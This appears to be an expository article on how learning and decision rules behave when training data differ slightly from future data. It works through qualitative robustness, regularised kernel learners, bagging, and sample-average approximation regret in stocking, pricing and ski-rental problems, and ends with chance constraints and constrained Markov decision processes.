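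A fixed penalty distorts the policy however much data arrive, which is the reason to let λ shrink. If the workshop minimises the average of (a − z_i)²/2 plus λa²/2, its setting is the average measurement divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, the setting stays about 9% too low at every sample size. The workshop can safely let λ shrink because squared loss is strongly convex even without the penalty. The setting's Lipschitz constant, 1/(1 + λ), rises only to 1 as λ goes to zero. The investor's objective gets all its curvature from the penalty, so a small λ is dangerous there.

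### Hampel's qualitative robustness

Statisticians studied stability at all sample sizes well before these results on machine learning. Frank Hampel's 1971 definition of qualitative robustness requires that a small enough shift barely changes the distribution of an estimator. The same limit on the size of the shift must work for every sample size n, whereas the definition by Guo and colleagues only requires it to work for large samples.

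In the version that Hable and Christmann use, the Prokhorov distance measures both the shift and the change in the estimator. Two distributions are within Prokhorov distance ε if we can pair their draws so that the paired points are more than ε apart with probability at most ε. A small Prokhorov shift can therefore combine small errors in many data points with large errors in a few. Convergence in this distance is the same as weak convergence.

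Hampel's theorem gives a condition for qualitative robustness that does not depend on the sample size n. An estimator that applies one fixed formula T to the sample's empirical distribution, as the mean and the median do, is qualitatively robust if T is continuous under weak convergence. When Q is close to P, a large sample from Q has an empirical distribution close to Q, and hence to P, so T returns almost the same value as it would for a large sample from P. Hable and Christmann rely on Cuevas's 1988 extension of the theorem to estimators whose output is a function.

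The mean fails this test when the data are unbounded. Suppose the true reading is always 0, but one in 1,000 is wrongly recorded as 1,000. A sample of ten readings has a mean of exactly 0 about 99% of the time, while the mean of 100,000 readings is usually close to 1. The Prokhorov distance between the true and recorded distributions is 0.001 whatever the sample size. Rarer, larger errors can move the mean just as far while that distance goes to zero. This is consistent with the lemma because the shift has a Wasserstein distance of 1. If all data lie in a bounded range, the mean is qualitatively robust.

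*Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* cites an estimate by Hampel and co-workers that gross errors commonly affect 1% to 10% of routine data.

The median resists rare large errors but can be more sensitive than the mean to small ones. The next table gives the changes in very large samples when the true readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Error in the readings | Wasserstein distance | Change in the mean | Change in the median |
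|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading is 0.01 too high | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One reading in 1,000 is 1,000 too high | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Every reading between 0.5 and 0.6 appears as 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.005 | up to 0.1 |

In the last row, half the readings lie below 0.5 and half at 0.6 or above, so any value from 0.5 to 0.6 is a median. The lemma does not cover the median, because moving the middle reading slightly moves the median by the same distance instead of 1/n of it. Hampel's theorem covers the median wherever exactly one value divides the distribution in half, but the median can jump where more than one value does. For example, the median of yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, is the majority vote, which jumps at p = ½.

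### Support vector machines and a shrinking penalty

Hable and Christmann prove that support vector machines with a fixed λ are qualitatively robust if the kernel is bounded and continuous and the loss meets three conditions. The loss must be continuous, it must be convex in the prediction, and its slope in the prediction must be bounded by a fixed constant. Common classification losses, such as the hinge and logistic losses, satisfy these conditions, but squared loss on unbounded data does not. They show that the fitted function depends continuously on P under weak convergence, then apply the extension of Hampel's theorem.

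They also prove that robustness fails under very mild conditions if λ goes to zero as the sample grows. Their counterexample has a simple numerical version. A shop predicts how many items a customer will return, and all its records concern one type of customer who never returns anything. Its prediction a for a second type is 0, because the penalty favours the smallest function that fits. Now a clerk's error turns a share ε of the records into customers of the second type who returned one item. If the kernel treats the two types as unrelated and the loss is the absolute error, the learner chooses a to minimise

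ε|1 − a| + λa².

The solution is a = ε/(2λ), capped at 1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the prediction is about 0.05 at every sample size. With the same ε and λ = 1/√n, it is about 0.05 for 100 records, 0.5 for 10,000 and 1 for a million. With this choice of λ, a large enough sample brings the prediction to 1 for any positive ε, however small.

Robustness therefore conflicts with universal consistency, another desirable property. A learner is universally consistent if its performance approaches the best achievable as data accumulate, whatever the distribution. All the proofs that Hable and Christmann knew of for the universal consistency of support vector machines let λ go to zero.

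*Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* proves qualitative robustness in large samples for convex losses and functions of limited size if λ stays above a positive floor. It proves the same for λ going to zero if only one function minimises the expected loss under P. The result also requires P and Q to satisfy a common limit on how often very large values occur. The customer example violates the uniqueness condition. The original records contain no customers of the second type, so every value of a fits them equally well and only the penalty selects a = 0.

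For smooth losses and under further conditions, the paper also proves the kind of bound that Guo and colleagues could not prove for the fitted function. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the fitted function under P and under Q is at most W(P, Q) times a constant that does not depend on n. This bounds F_n if the score is Lipschitz in the fitted function.

### Averaging over many models

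Bagging trains the same learner on many random subsets of the sample and averages the outputs, whereas regularisation changes what the learner minimises. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) prove in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that bagging stabilises any learner with bounded outputs, with no assumption about the data. For any training set and any input x, their guarantee limits the share of data points whose removal would change the averaged prediction at x by more than a chosen amount.

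If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each subset contains half the data, we can calculate a limit on how much removing one data point typically changes the average prediction. After the removal, the average covers only the subsets that did not contain the point. It can differ much from the original average only if the output is strongly correlated with whether a subset contains the point, and a bounded output cannot be strongly correlated with the presence of many points. The root-mean-square change over all n removals is at most 1/(2√(n − 1)). With 10,001 data points, at most 1% of them can change the prediction by more than 0.05 when removed individually.

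The guarantee allows a few points to have a larger effect, and it covers removing only one point at a time. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends it to removing several points. This is closer to a distribution shift, since a total variation distance of ε corresponds to replacing about nε of the n points.

The lemma requires each data point's effect to be of order 1/n, so an effect of order 1/√n is still too large. Keeping the subsets at a fixed size m as the sample grows reduces the effect to order 1/n. Each data point is in only a fraction m/n of the subsets, so replacing it changes the averaged output by at most m/n times the range of possible outputs. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the expected output therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most m in total variation, for every n.

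Suppose the shop has 10,001 answers, takes a majority vote in every possible subset of 101, and deploys option 1 with probability equal to the share of subsets that vote yes. Each subset is a sample of 101 independent visitors, so F_n equals the expected performance of the plain majority rule with 101 visitors. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises F_n by 0.08, compared with 0.48 for a single majority vote over all 10,001 answers. With subsets of 5,001, the rise is 0.42, so bagging with half the data helps little here. Small subsets also make the shop slower to recognise a real improvement, as a smaller survey would.

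The shop loses this stability if it deploys option 1 whenever more than half the subsets vote yes. By symmetry, that happens exactly when more than half of all visitors vote yes, so the shop is again using the majority rule on all 10,001 answers, and the shift raises F_n by 0.48. The averaged vote remains stable, because changing one answer moves it by at most 101/10,001, or about 0.01. But when the averaged vote is near ½, a change of that size can reverse the decision. The theorem by Soloff and colleagues limits the change in an averaged prediction, but not in a decision that compares this prediction with a threshold.

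A policy can avoid the threshold by taking the averaged action, provided the average of several good actions is also good. That condition can fail in driving. If half the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

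## Which decision problems tolerate a shift, and which do not?

A learner that jumps between two decisions loses little if both score almost equally well. In the shop's survey, the answers were nearly tied but the decisions' scores were not close. In many practical problems, the data and the score are more closely linked. A baker who relies on past requests is scored on future ones. If requests come at similar rates in both periods, the choice that looks best in her records must score nearly as well tomorrow as the best choice available.

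Whether SAA tolerates a shift depends on how the payoff function fits the distance used to measure the shift. Besbes and colleagues build a general theory on this link (peer-reviewed version in *Management Science*, 2025). SAA performs well when a shop orders stock for unknown demand, but it can lose all the revenue when a seller sets a price and every past observation is slightly off.

### A future within ε of the past

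The next data point, which will determine the score, has distribution P. Each past data point i has its own distribution Q_i, within distance ε of P. The decision-maker knows ε and the type of distance, but not P or any Q_i. Besbes and colleagues judge a learner by its worst-case regret, the largest expected regret over all P and all permitted Q_i, as the number of data points n grows without limit.

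As the number of samples grows, the observed data resemble the average of the distributions Q_i, which also lies within ε of P in total variation, Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distance. We can therefore analyse SAA as if all its data came from a single distribution Q within ε of P. With unlimited data from P, SAA would have zero regret in the problems below, so any regret it has with unlimited data from Q is due to the shift.

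### Why regret is at most twice the change in score

Write G(x, P) for the expected score of decision x when the data point comes from P. Let x_P be the best decision under P and x_Q the best under Q, which is the one SAA finds. Let Δ be the largest difference between G(x, P) and G(x, Q) for any single decision x. Then

G(x_Q, P) ≥ G(x_Q, Q) − Δ ≥ G(x_P, Q) − Δ ≥ G(x_P, P) − 2Δ.

The outer steps each replace one distribution with the other, which adds an error of at most Δ. The middle step holds because x_Q is the best decision under Q. SAA's regret is therefore at most 2Δ.

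The baker example shows that the factor of two can be necessary. Suppose customers ask for the cake on 54% of days, but the baker's records, however long, show requests on just under 50%. She never bakes and scores 0.46, whereas always baking would score 0.54, so her regret is 0.08. The shift changes the expected score of each decision by only half that, making baking look 0.04 worse than it is and not baking look 0.04 better.

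The proof does not require x_Q to be close to x_P. Suppose a shop faces demand for either 0 or 100 units, and each unit left over or missing costs €1. The cheapest order is 0 if demand is high on fewer than half of days, and 100 if it is high on more than half. If the true share of high-demand days is 51% but the share in the shop's records is 49%, the shop orders 0 and pays €51 a day on average instead of €49. The order is as far from the best one as it can be, but the regret is only €2 a day. SAA can therefore be robust without the strong convexity that kept the policy itself stable in regularised learning.

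### The approximation parameter

To turn 2Δ into a guarantee we need to bound Δ by a multiple of ε. Total variation, Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distance all have a common form, which makes this possible. Each equals the largest difference between the averages of a test function under P and under Q, and they differ only in which test functions they allow:

- Total variation allows every function with values between 0 and 1.
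- Kolmogorov distance allows step functions that equal 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it.
- Wasserstein distance allows functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric. The payoff of each decision is a function of the data point, and Besbes and colleagues introduce an approximation parameter, λ, that measures how large a multiple of the test functions is needed to build these payoff functions. A shift of size ε changes the expected payoff of any decision by at most λε, so SAA's regret is at most 2λε. If no finite multiple is enough, the distance does not bound the change in expected payoff, and this argument gives no guarantee.

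As in the bounds for a fixed decision, λ is the payoff's largest range under total variation distance and its largest Lipschitz constant under Wasserstein distance. Under Kolmogorov distance, λ is the total amount the payoff rises and falls as the data point moves from one end of its range to the other, because we can build the payoff from steps whose heights add up to that total.

### Three problems and their rates

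Suppose every data point lies between 0 and M.

In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders x units of stock before it knows the demand z. It pays a fixed amount for each unit of unmet demand and another for each unit left over. The cost is a V-shaped function of z with its lowest point at z = x. It has no jumps and is never steeper than the larger of the two unit costs.

In the pricing problem, a seller offers a good at price x to a buyer who values it at z. The seller earns x if z is at least x and nothing otherwise. As a function of z, revenue jumps from 0 to x at z = x.

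In the ski-rental problem, a skier rents skis for 1 per unit of time and can buy them at any moment for b. The decision x is how long to rent before buying. A trip of length z costs z if it ends by time x and x + b if it lasts longer, so the cost jumps by b just after z = x.

The table gives worst-case regret with unlimited data, ignoring constant factors and treating unit costs as fixed. For ski rental, M is much larger than b.

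| Problem | Distance | SAA | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking | Total variation or Kolmogorov | Mε | Mε |
| Stocking | Wasserstein | ε | ε |
| Pricing | Total variation or Kolmogorov | Mε | Mε |
| Pricing | Wasserstein | M, however small ε is | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | Total variation or Kolmogorov | Mε | bε ln(1/ε) |
| Ski rental | Wasserstein | b, however small ε is | √(bε) |

The factor M appears under total variation and Kolmogorov distance because a share ε of the data can be wrong by the full width of the range. If demand is 10,000 instead of 0 on one day in a hundred, the error matters ten times as much as if demand were 1,000 on that day. Under Wasserstein distance, the range does not matter in the stocking problem, because fewer data points can shift when each shifts farther.

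Where SAA achieves the best rate, no other method using the same data can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For example, consider pricing under a shift of up to ε in total variation, and suppose half of past buyers valued the good at M and half at M/2. Either price would have earned M/2 per buyer. The true share of high-value buyers may be ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the seller cannot tell which from the records. Compared with the best price, a seller who charges M/2 loses Mε per buyer in the first case, and one who charges more than M/2 loses at least Mε per buyer in the second.

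### How a price that fits the data can earn nothing

Suppose all past buyers valued a good at 1. SAA sets a price of 1, which is the best price for those data. If every future buyer values the good at 0.99, the Wasserstein distance between past and future is only 0.01, but no one buys. Revenue is zero, while a price of 0.99 would have earned 0.99. A smaller shift does not reduce the regret. If future buyers value the good at 0.9999, revenue is still zero and the regret rises to 0.9999.

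The same shift hardly matters in the stocking problem. If past demand was always 100 units and future demand is 99, a shop that orders 100 has one unit left over, which is only 1% of its stock. In the pricing problem, a price that is 1% too high loses the whole sale. The Lipschitz constant of the payoff reflects this difference: it is finite for stocking and infinite for pricing. Hard limits on a decision can cause similar jumps in the payoff.

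Rounding the records can cause the failure even if the buyers don't change. Suppose buyers' true values are spread evenly between €9.50 and €10.50, but a survey rounds them all to €10. SAA sets the price at €10, half the buyers refuse, and the seller earns €5 per visitor. Everyone would have bought at €9.50. Rounding moved each value by €0.25 on average and cost the seller €4.50 per visitor.

In many markets the same kind of error does little harm. If recorded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, SAA sets a price of 0.50. If every true value is 0.01 lower, 49% of buyers accept that price instead of 50%, and the seller earns 0.245. The best price for the true values, 0.495, would earn only 0.000025 more. The failure occurs only when many recorded values bunch at or just above the chosen price. Besbes and colleagues include this case because their guarantee must hold for every possible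 P and Q.

### Why the best discount is of order √ε

A seller can protect against small errors by charging slightly less than SAA recommends. In the earlier case, where every past buyer valued the good at 1 and ε = 0.01, a seller who charges 0.90 loses a buyer only if that buyer's value has fallen by more than 0.10. If more than a tenth of buyers' values had fallen that far, the average movement would exceed 0.01. So at least 90% of buyers still accept, and revenue is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

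For a general discount δ, at most a share ε/δ of buyers can refuse, so revenue is at least

(1 − δ)(1 − ε/δ) = 1 + ε − δ − ε/δ.

A larger discount earns less from each sale, but a smaller one risks losing more buyers. The sum of these two losses, δ and ε/δ, is smallest when they are equal, at δ = √ε. Guaranteed revenue is then (1 − √ε)².

| Price, with ε = 0.01 | Buyers who may refuse | Guaranteed revenue |
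|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 2% | 0.49 |

If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the best discount falls only from 0.10 to 0.01.

The argument extends to any distribution of past values up to M. Pair past buyers with future buyers so that their values differ by ε on average. At most a share ε/δ of the pairs differ by more than δ. If the seller takes SAA's price x and charges x − δ, nearly as many future buyers accept as past buyers would have accepted at x. Expected revenue is therefore at most δ + Mε/δ below what x earned on the past data. The same reasoning with past and future exchanged shows that the best revenue on the past data was at most δ + Mε/δ below the best future revenue. Hence the regret is at most

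2(δ + Mε/δ),

which equals 4√(Mε) at the best discount, δ = √(Mε). In the rounding example the discount is €1.62, and the resulting price of €8.38 sells to every visitor. The regret falls from €4.50 to €1.12.

No other learner can achieve a better rate. When all past values are 1, the seller cannot infer the direction of the shift from the data, so they must choose a single discount δ for all possible shifts. If buyers have not changed, the regret is δ. If a share ε/δ of them now value the good at just under 1 − δ, those buyers refuse, although a marginally lower price would have sold to everyone, and the regret is about (1 − δ)ε/δ. For ε = 0.01, the two regrets are equal when δ is about 0.095, so every price has a worst-case regret of at least 0.095. Choosing the price at random can improve the constant but not the rate.

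With the discount, the loss under a Wasserstein shift of size ε grows like √ε, so performance is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The protective discount is expensive when the errors are of another kind. In the market with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.10 raises the regret from 0.000025 to about 0.009. In a market where all past values are 1 and the only threat is a Kolmogorov shift of 0.01, at least 99% of buyers still accept a price of 1. SAA's regret is therefore at most 0.01, while discounting to 0.90 could lose ten times that amount. Before changing SAA's price, a seller needs to know whether the records contain many small errors or a few large ones.

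### Why ski rental causes trouble under every distance

In ski rental, small errors in trip length have the same effect as small errors in buyers' values. Suppose skis cost €1 an hour to rent and €10 to buy, and half of past trips lasted exactly 1 hour and half lasted 100. Buying at once costs €10, and always renting costs €50.50 on average. SAA chooses to rent for an hour and then buy, which costs only €6 on average because the short trips end before the purchase.

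If the short trips instead last 1.01 hours, a Wasserstein shift of 0.005, every skier buys after an hour, including those who need the skis for only 36 more seconds. The average cost rises to €11, while a skier who rented slightly longer before buying would pay €6.01 on average. As in pricing, a smaller shift does not reduce the loss.

The remedy is to rent for longer than SAA's choice, so that the skier avoids buying just before a trip ends. Renting for an extra time δ adds at most δ in rent, and at most a share ε/δ of trips can outlast the longer wait and cause an unnecessary purchase at price b. The total is of order δ + bε/δ, which is smallest at δ = √(bε), or about 0.22 hours in the example. If the skier rents for 1.2 hours, the average cost with the longer trips is €6.105, about ten cents above the best possible. Even the worst shift of this size could lengthen at most 2.5% of trips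 by more than 0.2 hours, so unnecessary purchases would add at most €0.25 to the average cost.

Under total variation and Kolmogorov distance, SAA's regret in ski rental does go to zero with ε, but it grows in proportion to the longest possible trip. For example, if trips last five more hours on average however long they have already lasted, continuing to rent costs €5 on average and buying costs €10, so with unlimited data SAA never buys. If 1% of future trips last 1,000 hours, the average cost rises from about €5 to about €15. If they last 10,000 hours, it rises to about €105.

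A skier who bought after 30 hours would pay about €5.36 on average if trips lasted 1,000 hours. This cap would have added almost nothing to past costs, when only one trip in 400 lasted 30 hours. Such a cap adds little cost in general. If SAA is still renting at time t, the expected remaining cost must be at most b, because otherwise buying at t would have been cheaper. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the trips that reach time t last another 2b. The share of trips still running therefore at least halves with every further 2b of renting. After a time of order b ln(1/ε), that share is below ε, so forcing a purchase then adds at most bε to the expected cost. With the cap, each misrecorded trip costs at most an amount of order b ln(1/ε), so a share ε of them gives the rate bε ln(1/ε), with no factor M.

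The stocking and pricing problems have no comparable way to remove M under these distances. A skier can limit the cost of an unexpectedly long trip by buying skis, but a shop that has ordered no units cannot avoid the cost of unexpectedly high demand.

### Extensions since 2024

More recent work focuses on the stocking problem, where SAA already achieves the best rate and the remaining gains come from better constants or from extra knowledge about the shift. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) simulates a newsvendor whose data come from several slightly different sources. When the decision is optimized for the estimated distribution, its average regret levels off well above zero as the sample grows. Decisions that allow for some error in the estimate have lower regret in some settings. This is consistent with the theory, because two learners with the same rate can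 have different constants.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a common way to allow for errors, considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the data and picks the decision with the best worst-case score. In the stocking problem, DRO with a Wasserstein distance selects the same order as SAA if demand can take any value. The worst shift of size ε moves a tiny share of demand extremely far and raises the cost of every order by the same amount, ε times the larger unit cost, so the ranking of the orders does not change. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points out this equivalence and restricts the permitted shifts to normal distributions so that the methods can differ. It then compares SAA with DRO and a related robust method for a shop with two products. In one experiment only the size of the shift is known, as in the framework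 of Besbes and colleagues, and in another only its direction is known.

DRO optimises the worst-case score, whereas Besbes and colleagues measure regret, and the two criteria can favour different decisions. A low order protects a shop's profit if demand collapses but loses sales if demand is high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) uses the newsvendor to argue that DRO can be too conservative for this reason, and minimises worst-case regret instead. In the pricing example, the two criteria lead to nearly the same price. Guaranteed revenue is highest at 0.90, and worst-case regret is smallest at about 0.905.

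A single ε for all past data describes drifting demand crudely. If demand moves by one unit a week, last week's observation is off by one unit and last year's by up to 52, so an ε large enough to cover both is too loose for the recent data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) weights past observations before placing a Wasserstein ball around them, or requires the future distribution to lie in several such balls at once. In simulations with changing demand, it tunes each method on 30 successive orders, then compares a final order with those from plain SAA and smoothing. Discarding old data reduces the shift but leaves fewer observations, which increases sampling noise.

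Observed context can also explain part of a shift. A bakery that knows tomorrow's weather can give more weight to past days with similar weather. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the case where the mix of contexts differs between past and future, and intersects Wasserstein balls to narrow the set of distributions that a decision must withstand. Mouchtaki's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Data-driven Decision-making*, analyses newsvendor policies that weight past data by relevance, a class that includes SAA, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods.

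### What the framework leaves out

The rates describe unlimited data, so they don't capture effects that occur with finite samples. For a newsvendor whose data all come from the future distribution, Mouchtaki finds that tens of observations are enough for very good performance, but that SAA can perform worse with more data.

The decision-maker must also know ε, because the discount depends on it. Suppose a seller plans for ε = 0.01 and charges 0.90, but the true shift is 0.04. As many as 40% of buyers may refuse, and guaranteed revenue falls to 0.54, compared with 0.64 for a seller who chose the right discount. If the true shift is slightly above 0.10, every buyer may refuse. Past data alone cannot determine ε, because ε is the gap between those data and a future that no one has observed yet.

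The framework's most important omission is data shaped by earlier decisions. In the framework, each past data point fully records demand, a buyer's value or a trip's length, and its distribution does not depend on what the decision-maker did. Real records are often less complete. A shop that stocked 100 units and sold out records sales of 100 whether demand was 101 or 300, and a seller who charged €10 learns only whether each visitor was willing to pay that much. The distance between records and true demand then depends on the earlier order or price. If the shop treats its sales as demand, SAA will never recommend an order above the shop's largest past order, however often it has sold out.

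## Why do thresholds and constraints make performance jump?

Performance jumps when a small shift in the training data makes the learner swap one decision for another that scores much better or worse. Without constraints, SAA swaps two decisions only where they score equally on the training data, so the swap loses little performance. A limit on harm, cost or risk can force the swap where one decision is far better than the other.

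With unlimited records, the baker changes her decision only at a request rate of ½, where baking and not baking score equally. The switch therefore doesn't make her performance jump, and an error of size ε in the records lowers her score by at most 2ε.

### A limit on harm

Suppose a warehouse can run its sorting robots slowly or fast. Slow handling earns €0.50 per parcel and damages nothing, while fast handling earns €1 per parcel and damages a share p of parcels. The company allows fast handling only if the recorded damage rate is at most 5%, and judges the policy by how much it earns.

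With unlimited data, the warehouse earns €1 per parcel if p is at most 0.05 and €0.50 if p is higher. Moving the recorded rate from 5% to 5.1% shifts the distribution by 0.001 in total variation and halves performance. With a finite sample, F_n has a steep slope near p = 0.05 instead of a jump, and the slope steepens as the sample grows.

If the true rate is 5% and the clerks record 5.1%, the warehouse gives up half its earnings for no benefit. If the true rate is 5.1% and the clerks record 5%, the warehouse earns €1 but breaks the limit. Judged by earnings alone, the second error would look like a success. For such cases, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) reports two numbers: how far a policy exceeds the limit, and its regret compared with the best policy under a limit relaxed by that amount. For the second error, the excess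 is 0.001 and the regret is zero.

### Mixing options, and the Lagrange multiplier

The jump disappears if the company limits only average damage and lets the warehouse handle some parcels fast and others slowly. When p exceeds 0.05, the warehouse can handle a share 0.05/p of parcels fast, and it earns

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05/p = 0.5 + 0.025/p.

At p = 0.051 it handles 98% of parcels fast and earns about €0.99. At p = 0.06 it earns €0.92, and at p = 0.10 it earns €0.75.

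The Lagrange multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable performance improves as the limit loosens. Each additional damaged parcel the company tolerates lets 1/p more parcels go fast, and each of these earns €0.50 more. The multiplier is therefore €0.50/p, or about €9.80 per damaged parcel at p = 0.051.

The multiplier is also a price for damage. If the company charged the warehouse €9.80 for each damaged parcel, fast handling would earn 1 − 9.80 × 0.051, or €0.50, the same as slow handling. A small change in the mix of the two would then cost the warehouse little.

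The same price also gives the sensitivity of earnings to p. If p rises slightly and the mix stays the same, damage rises by the fast share, 0.05/p, times the increase in p. Multiplying by the price gives an earnings loss of 0.025/p² per unit of p, which matches the slope of the earnings formula. At p = 0.05 this loss is 10 per unit of p, so an increase of one tenth of a percentage point costs about one cent. Re-optimising the mix does not change the slope, by the envelope theorem, because small adjustments near an optimum have no first-order effect.

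A multiplier is accurate only near the distribution used to compute it. At a recorded rate of 4.9%, the limit does not bind, so the multiplier is zero. This zero does not reflect the slope of 10 just above 5%, or the jump there if the warehouse cannot mix.

### When the best achievable performance is continuous

The maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, gives general conditions under which the best achievable score is a continuous function of the distribution. The score must vary continuously with the decision and the distribution together. The permitted decisions must form a closed and bounded set that also varies continuously with the distribution. In particular, every decision permitted under P must have permitted decisions close to it under every nearby Q.

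The pricing problem violates the first condition, because the seller loses the sale when the price exceeds the buyer's value by any amount. The warehouse without mixing violates the condition on the permitted set. That set contains both speeds at p = 0.05 but only the slow one just above 0.05, so no permitted option is close to fast handling.

With mixing, a simple requirement restores continuity. Slater's condition requires a strictly feasible policy, meaning one that stays below the limit with some slack ξ. Suppose a shift raises the harm of any policy by at most ε. The old optimum may now exceed the limit by ε, but the agent can follow the slack policy in a share ε/ξ of cases and the old optimum in the rest. This lowers average harm by ε, which is enough to meet the limit. If scores span a range B, the agent loses at most

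B ε/ξ.

For the warehouse, B is 0.5 and slow handling has a slack of 0.05, so the bound is 10ε, which matches the slope at p = 0.05. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) uses a similar bound for policies that act over many steps. It limits the multipliers to a range whose size is inversely proportional to (1 − γ)ξ, where γ is the discount factor.

A stricter limit leaves less slack. If the company tolerates damage to only one parcel in a thousand, ξ is 0.001 and the slope reaches 500. If it tolerates none, even slow handling has no slack, and mixing no longer helps. The warehouse can then handle everything fast at p = 0 but must handle everything slowly at any positive p, so earnings again jump from €1 to €0.50.

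When a constraint has no slack, a shift can also leave no permitted decision. Tian and Royset (2025), in *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations*, give an example in which the decision-maker chooses x to minimise x², on condition that an event unaffected by x has probability at least ½. If the probability is exactly ½, the best choice is x = 0, but if it is slightly lower, no x satisfies the condition.

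In another of their examples, sampling noise alone leaves SAA with no permitted decision, whatever the sample size. The constraint requires a quantity to average zero. It does under the true distribution, which is uniform from −1 to 1, but the average of a finite sample is almost never exactly zero. A real learner would need a fallback rule for this case, and its performance would then depend on that rule.

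The maximum theorem also applies to decisions. As Q approaches P, the decisions that are optimal under Q approach the set of decisions that are optimal under P. The learner's decision converges if this set has only one member, but can jump between members if it has several. The jump does not lower performance when the evaluation uses the same score that the learner optimises, since all members of the set have the same score under P, but it can lower performance a lot when the evaluation uses another score. In the shop's survey, both pages satisfy equally many visitors at p = ½, but the evaluation gives 1 to the new page and 0 to the old one.

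### Constraints on probabilities

Many planners face a chance constraint, which requires them to meet a condition with at least a stated probability instead of limiting an average. Suppose a shop wants to order as little stock as possible while meeting all demand on at least 95% of days. If demand is 100 units on 95% of the days in its records and 1,000 on the rest, it orders 100. If demand is instead 100 on only 94.9% of those days, the shop has to order 1,000.

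The jump occurs because no demand lies between 100 and 1,000. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the shop orders 950, and a total variation shift of 0.001 moves the order by at most one unit. With this demand, a small change in the required probability moves the smallest permitted order by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Metric regularity is a general condition of this kind. It requires a decision's distance from the nearest permitted decision to be at most a fixed multiple of the amount by which it violates the constraints. *Metric regularity and quantitative stability in stochastic programs with probabilistic constraints* (Henrion and Römisch, 1999) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for metric regularity. The paper also bounds how far the optimal decisions move in a convex problem whose objective grows at least quadratically away from its optimum.

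The choice of distance matters here, as it did for prices. If true demand is 101 units on the days when the records show 100, an order of 100 is never enough, and the service level falls from 95% to zero. This shift is large in total variation but at most one unit in Wasserstein distance. In *Distribution sensitivity in stochastic programming*, Römisch and Schultz therefore use a distance based on the probabilities of events for chance constraints. For problems in which the planner can pay to correct a decision afterwards, they use the bounded Lipschitz metric, which, like the Wasserstein distance, treats small movements of data points as small shifts. The score doesn't jump in these problems because an emergency order to cover a one-unit shortage costs little.

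Rachev and Römisch (2002), in *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming*, tailor the distance to the problem by using the functions that appear in it. Their minimal information metric is the largest difference between these functions' averages under P and Q. For the shop, the functions indicate whether demand exceeds a given order, so the metric is the Kolmogorov distance between the two demand distributions. Even a Kolmogorov shift of 0.001 makes the shop's order jump from 100 to 1,000, so these stability theorems also need conditions on how the permitted set responds.

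### Limits on policies that act over time

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step, with each action affecting the next state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its total discounted reward while keeping one or more total discounted costs within limits. A single policy can be optimal from every starting state when there are no constraints, but this is generally not possible with constraints, because each limit applies to all starting states together.

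The effect appears even in a version of the warehouse with one step per parcel. Suppose the robots can see whether a parcel is sturdy or fragile, and fast handling damages 2% of sturdy parcels and 10% of fragile ones. The average damage rate can be at most 5%. If half the parcels are fragile, the best policy handles all sturdy parcels and 80% of fragile ones fast, which earns €0.95 per parcel. If only 40% are fragile, the best policy handles 95% of the fragile ones fast, so the right treatment of a fragile parcel depends on how many other parcels are fragile.

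Tercan and Ozay use multipliers to bound the loss without solving the problem again. In the example the multiplier is 0.5/0.10, or €5 per damaged parcel. At this price a sturdy parcel is worth 1 − 5 × 0.02, or €0.90, and a fragile parcel €0.50 at either speed. The damage allowance is worth 5 × 0.05, or €0.25. If a share f of parcels is fragile, no policy within the limit can earn more than

0.90(1 − f) + 0.50f + 0.25 = 1.15 − 0.40f.

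The bound holds for every f. A policy within the limit does no more damage than its allowance, so adding the allowance to its total and subtracting the damage cannot lower that total.

If the warehouse planned for f = 0.5 and the true share is 0.4, the existing policy earns €0.96 and damages 4.4% of parcels. The bound is €0.99, so Tercan and Ozay's method guarantees a regret of at most €0.03. If the true share is 0.6, the same policy damages 5.6% of parcels and breaks the limit.

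In numerical tests, this bound was the tightest of three. A second bound treats the new starting distribution as a perturbation of a linear programme. It was looser by up to two orders of magnitude, but it also limits how far the optimal value can fall. The third was the loosest and requires solving the problem separately for every starting state.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study changes in the limit itself. They note that a small change in a limit can make the optimal policy jump, but they identify changes that need only a small adjustment. With one constraint, there is an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in every state but one, where it randomises between two actions. Small changes in the limit then alter only the probabilities of those two actions. In the warehouse with half the parcels fragile, moving the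 average damage limit between 1% and 6% changes only the share of fragile parcels that go fast. Outside that range, a different part of the policy has to change.

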